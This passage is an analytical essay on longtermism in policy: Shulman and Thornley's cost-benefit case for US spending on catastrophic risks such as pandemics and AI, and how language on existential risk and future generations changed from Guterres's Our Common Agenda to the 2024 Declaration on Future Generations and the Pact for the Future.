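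Shulman and Thornley's alternative begins with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 per cent chance of at least one such disaster, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. With a world population under nine billion, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

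They then propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, a system to detect new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

They value the lives saved using the US Department of Transportation's figures for a "statistical life", which are based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, a statistical life is worth $7 million, which is about the lowest figure the department uses.

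| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1 percentage points | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7 per cent | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Share going to Americans alive today | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

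The package therefore passes the test even if the government ignores foreigners and everyone not yet born. Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to be unfavourable to their case. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3 per cent discount rate and their own best guess of a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like this one and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is a judgement, and how plausible it seems depends on the size of the original risk. If the risk is 1.85 per cent a decade, the package would have to remove about a twentieth of it, but if Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it would have to remove more than half.

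The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it does not depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. These measures account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

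Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. They argue that the best measures would pass a cost-benefit test anyway, and that each further measure has less risk left to remove. For example, if safer laboratories and early detection would each halve a 1 per cent risk from engineered pathogens, the first to be adopted would remove half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. This expectation is sensible, but they illustrate it with invented numbers and do not measure it.

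Refuges, where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and rebuild, are an exception. They would save few people now alive, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify little spending on them. Shulman and Thornley would add whatever citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern for the future. At $5 per American, that would raise $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more, but should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens will support. Otherwise, they fear, people will suspect longtermists of wanting to use the state to impose sacrifices on them.

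Ord disagrees that longtermism goes too far. He prefers a broad definition that also counts someone who feels part of an unbroken chain of 10,000 generations and refuses to belong to the one that breaks it. That definition would include many people who have never done expected-value calculations with numbers as large as 10^24, perhaps including some of the diplomats who wrote UNESCO's article on perpetuating humankind. Ord adds that believing people at all times have equal worth does not commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice, just as believing this about people in all countries does not. A longtermist can accept limits on what a government may force people to give up.

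Shulman and Thornley concede much of this. They were criticizing the argument from the vast number of future lives, and they accept that other longtermist arguments do not overshoot. They still object that a finance ministry can't use those arguments to work out how much risk a measure must remove, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. That seems right, and it gives officials a good reason to prefer cost-benefit analysis whatever they think of longtermism.

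The budget itself is less open to dispute. Ord has suggested raising global spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to about 0.1 per cent of annual world output, and perhaps eventually to 1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States about 0.2 per cent of its output a year.

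## The United Nations: from Our Common Agenda to the Declaration on Future Generations, 2021 to 2026

Ord also took the case for reducing existential risk to the United Nations. In 2020 he wrote on the subject for the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report*. The next year he was one of many outside experts who advised on Secretary-General António Guterres's report on how the UN should change. Member states had asked for the report on the UN's 75th anniversary, and Guterres released it in September 2021 as *Our Common Agenda*.

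### Longtermist words in Our Common Agenda

Effective altruists noticed the report at once. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, Moorhouse and Balwit (2021) gave other members of the movement a list of its proposals and thought the proposals showed unexpectedly strong interest from the UN. Ord said he had never imagined seeing so many proposals of this kind in one UN report.

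Guterres used the word "long-termism" to mean the opposite of short-termism, a much milder idea than the philosophers' view. His proposed Futures Lab would bring together forecasters and planners and help governments to "enhance long-termism, forward action and adaptability". In the same paragraph of *Our Common Agenda*, he asked for decision-making that "values instead of discounts the future". That is closer to Greaves and MacAskill, who reject such discounting, but Guterres did not develop the idea.

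His use of "existential" is nearer to Ord's. He wrote that in the nuclear age humanity "acquired the power to bring about its own extinction", and that existential risks could now also come from new technology, climate change and diseases spreading from animals. He wanted the UN to define and identify these risks better, but to act without waiting for agreed definitions. Elsewhere in the report he called the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale an existential risk, which hardly fits Ord's definition.

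Guterres's first recommendation was a plan to vaccinate the world against Covid-19. He also proposed a report on global risks every five years and an Emergency Platform, a plan for bringing leaders together in a major crisis. He wanted new preparations to be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", whereas longtermists usually single out AI and engineered pandemics.

Our Common Agenda suggested a declaration on future generations and a Special Envoy to represent people expected to be born "over the coming century", which would have excluded anyone born after about 2121. It also suggested that the Trusteeship Council, a UN body that had overseen territories on their way to independence and had been idle since 1994, could become a forum acting on behalf of succeeding generations. At the national level, it recommended commissioners for future generations, like the one in Wales.

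Ord is on record advising the UN not to treat "future generations" as another name for the young, and urging international bodies to start dealing with dangers worse than Covid-19, including existential risks. Both points appear in the finished report, but this does not show that Ord put them there. By one researcher's account, people at several existential-risk organisations had been talking to UN officials for more than five years. UNESCO's member states had written about the survival of humankind in 1997. The idea of an envoy also predated Ord's advice, since Guterres's predecessor had proposed one in 2013. Ord may have sharpened the language, and his advice probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

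### Two briefs in 2023

The declaration gave longtermists a specific document to influence. In *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023) proposed what it should contain. Thomas Hale is a professor of public policy at Oxford, and his other co-authors were Ord and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who runs the American think tank New America. A first version of their brief dates from August 2022.

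They wanted a short text, noting that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has fewer than 1,800 words, and warned that drafters would face pressure to add "parochial interests and pet issues". They looked for issues where present choices are within collective control and have important effects that last far into the future. They chose four subjects: a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development.

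On existential risk, Hale and colleagues argued that a declaration should not assume that future generations will exist. The Brundtland definition does assume this, so their proposal would have filled a gap. They also wanted governments to take account of unlikely risks, and used the same seat-belt comparison as Greaves and MacAskill.

They argued that the world does far too little about these risks even if only living people count. They thought humanity might have as many generations ahead of it as the roughly 10,000 behind it, but their argument did not rest on astronomical numbers. Before Covid-19, the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on preventing pandemics, and projections put the lasting cost of Covid-19 above $50 trillion. Their section on long-term development is partly about extreme poverty, and a supporter of sustainable development could agree with almost all of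 it.

Guterres's own brief, published in March 2023, comes closer to longtermism than any of the other UN texts. He suggested that states recognise "an era of existential threats" and commit to the continued existence of humanity, a commitment he based on UNESCO's declaration. The brief also defined "future-proofing" as improving institutions' capacity to enhance humanity's long-term survival, and cited the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance as one group working on the idea.

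The brief also cites the August 2022 version of Hale and colleagues' paper for the modest point that no present problem can be solved without a longer-term perspective, which Guterres described as a common view in the consultations. The citation shows that his staff knew the paper, but they need not have taken the language of existential risk from it, since that language was already in *Our Common Agenda*.

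That point supports his claim that there is "no trade-off" between present and future needs. Member states had asked how to balance duties to the living and the unborn, and Guterres replied that earlier action on climate change and pandemics would have helped people today as well. He was right about pandemics, where Shulman and Thornley's figures also suggest that prevention pays for itself within a lifetime. But refuges, which they discuss as an exception, do involve a trade-off, and the brief gives governments no guidance on how to handle it.

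Guterres reported that in 2022, when Fiji and the Netherlands led consultations on the declaration, some states wanted it to include a firm commitment to identify, manage and monitor existential risks. The Trusteeship Council proposal "did not find favour", and Guterres replaced it with a commission on future generations that would report to the General Assembly. He warned that without a standing forum, the UN risked repeating its pattern of "strong rhetoric not backed by any practical means of implementation".

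### What the negotiators changed

Existential risk had disappeared from the text by the time negotiations over the wording began. The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, from March 2024, does not mention it. Neither do the later drafts, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*, or the final *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which world leaders adopted that September. The last round of bargaining therefore cannot explain its absence, although other wording did change between drafts.

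| Subject | Zero draft | Second revision | Third revision | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving in prosperity | "Rights" of future generations | "Opportunity" | "Opportunity" | "Opportunity" |
| Health | Rights of future generations | Right of future generations | A right, with no mention of future generations as its holders | As in the third revision |
| Special Envoy | "Encourage" the appointment (an option) | "Request" it (an option) | "Take note" of the proposal | "Take note" of the proposal |
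| Nuclear weapons | Absent | Absent | "A safer world without nuclear weapons" | Absent |
| The Brundtland formula | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Follow-up | Options include a yearly forum | Options include a review every five years | One review meeting | One review meeting |

The removal of the word "rights" matters most to lawyers. In 2021 Hale wrote in *‘Our Common Agenda’* that a declaration could give future people legal standing. Hale and colleagues accepted that a declaration creates no legal duties by itself, but judges and lawmakers can draw on one. Germany's constitutional court had already used a constitutional clause on future generations to impose climate obligations on the government. A lawyer in a similar case could have made a stronger argument from a right than from an opportunity.

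The removal of the Brundtland formula is odder, since it had defined sustainable development for nearly forty years. The zero draft linked the fight against poverty to meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their needs". By the second revision, a pledge to establish "a more prosperous foundation" for those generations had replaced this wording. Leaders still promised in the Declaration to meet present demands in a way that safeguards future needs and interests, so the idea remains in weaker words. Nobody replaced the formula with anything about human survival, on which governments promised less in 2024 than UNESCO's members had in 1997.

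The text also grew in the way Hale and colleagues had feared. The zero draft has seven guiding principles and ten commitments, while the adopted text has ten principles and thirteen commitments. Negotiators added family-friendly policies, the return of cultural property, and physical education and sport, and gave migration its own commitment. Most of these are worthwhile aims, but few would pass Hale and colleagues' test of lasting far into the future.

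The Declaration differs from longtermism more in one sentence of its preamble than in anything it omits. In that sentence, leaders acknowledged that investing in peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law is "the most effective way" to safeguard future generations. Effective altruists also ask what does the most good, and the longtermists among them usually answer that it is reducing existential risk. The governments gave a different answer without offering evidence or comparing the options. They may be partly right, because a more peaceful world would face less danger of nuclear war.

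The Declaration contains several commitments that longtermists want. Governments promised to use foresight, strengthen "anticipatory risk analyses", prepare for "future global shocks" and promote assessments of the future impact of policy. These assessments resemble John and MacAskill's posterity impact assessments. None of the promises has a deadline or a budget, and each government can decide how far to go.

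### Existential risk in the Pact

The Declaration is an annex to the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, which still refers to existential risk. In the Pact's opening, the same leaders wrote that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many of them caused by human choices. In the chapter on peace and security, members expressed concern about the growing risk of a nuclear war that "could pose an existential threat to humanity".

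Governments were therefore willing to use the term in a general warning and in a passage about nuclear war, but they left it out of the Declaration on Future Generations. Longtermists would have included it there, since the loss of all future generations is their main reason for giving extinction special importance. The leaders also called poverty "the greatest global challenge", a ranking that a strong longtermist would reject.

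The successive drafts do not show which states asked for which changes. Nuclear-armed states may have asked to remove the clause on a world without nuclear weapons, since they had an obvious interest in doing so, but this is a guess. The only public dispute at the adoption was over a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty. According to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria were among the states behind it. The amendment failed, and the Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus on 22 September 2024.

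According to the United Nations record of that meeting, one speaker complained that the coordinators of the negotiations had decided alone what went into each document. The speaker was attacking the process and had reason to exaggerate, but if the complaint is even partly true, some of the changes may be the coordinators' compromises rather than the demands of any particular state.

### Two readings of the UN's longtermism

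UN officials say the UN adopted the idea of longtermism before the longtermist movement did. Devex, a news organisation that covers international development, reported that officials trace the idea to the UN Charter of 1945. According to Devex, the UN has its own version of longtermism but rarely uses the word, partly to keep its distance from some of the movement's more notorious promoters.

The officials are right that concern for future generations, an interest in human survival and even the proposal for an envoy all came before Ord advised Guterres. But longtermism goes beyond concern for future people to make a claim about how much the distant future matters compared with the present, and the Charter makes no such claim. Guterres himself wrote in 2021 that short-term calculations still dominated policymaking, which also suggests that the UN had not been "doing longtermism" since 1945.

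Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach were more suspicious. In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism: An Ethical Trojan Horse*, they saw longtermism throughout *Our Common Agenda* and worried about what it might justify. They argued that people who give great moral weight to future generations might feel obliged to pursue gene editing that could produce more capable humans, while people who put the living first might restrict the research more strictly.

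An effective altruist replied in *Carnegie Council misunderstands longtermism* that the critics made it seem as if longtermists had to ignore the present, which the writer had never heard any effective altruist recommend. This is a fair defence of MacAskill's weaker claim, but a less convincing one of strong longtermism, which does put the far future first. The gene-editing example has its own problem, because concern for the far future can also make people too cautious about research, as Shulman and Thornley feared.

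The Carnegie criticism is right about some of the UN's vocabulary but wrong about its priorities. Guterres wrote about extinction and future generations in terms that longtermists recognised. But he put vaccines, human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals first, gave his envoy a time horizon of a century and later denied that the future could compete with the present. Longtermism had had little influence on the UN by September 2024, and the Declaration has less longtermist content than the report that proposed it.

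### The envoy and the review of 2028

In UN usage, to "take note" of a proposal is neither to approve nor to reject it. Guterres was still free to appoint an envoy, and in his 2023 brief he had said he intended to. His office was due to prepare terms of reference and a budget proposal by 31 July 2025, and the UN page that tracks the Pact lists this step as complete. In December 2025 the same page described the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and UN80, a programme of internal reform. Guterres does not seem to have appointed an envoy by December 2026.

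On that page, UN staff also write that the 2024 Declaration enshrined the goal of safeguarding future generations in an international agreement "for the first time". That claim is hard to reconcile with UNESCO's earlier declaration, or with officials' statements to Devex that the UN had been safeguarding future generations all along.

Guterres's successor will probably make the decision about an envoy, because Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. The Security Council had not agreed on a successor after ten straw polls, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the latest poll, but two permanent members opposed her, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. It is therefore not yet known whether the next Secretary-General will consider the envoy a priority. American funding cuts have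 also hit the organisation hard.

The next fixed date is September 2028, when the General Assembly's 83rd session opens and heads of state and government will review the Pact. During the session the Assembly will also hold a high-level meeting on the Declaration, for which the Secretary-General must report on what governments and the UN have done to carry it out.
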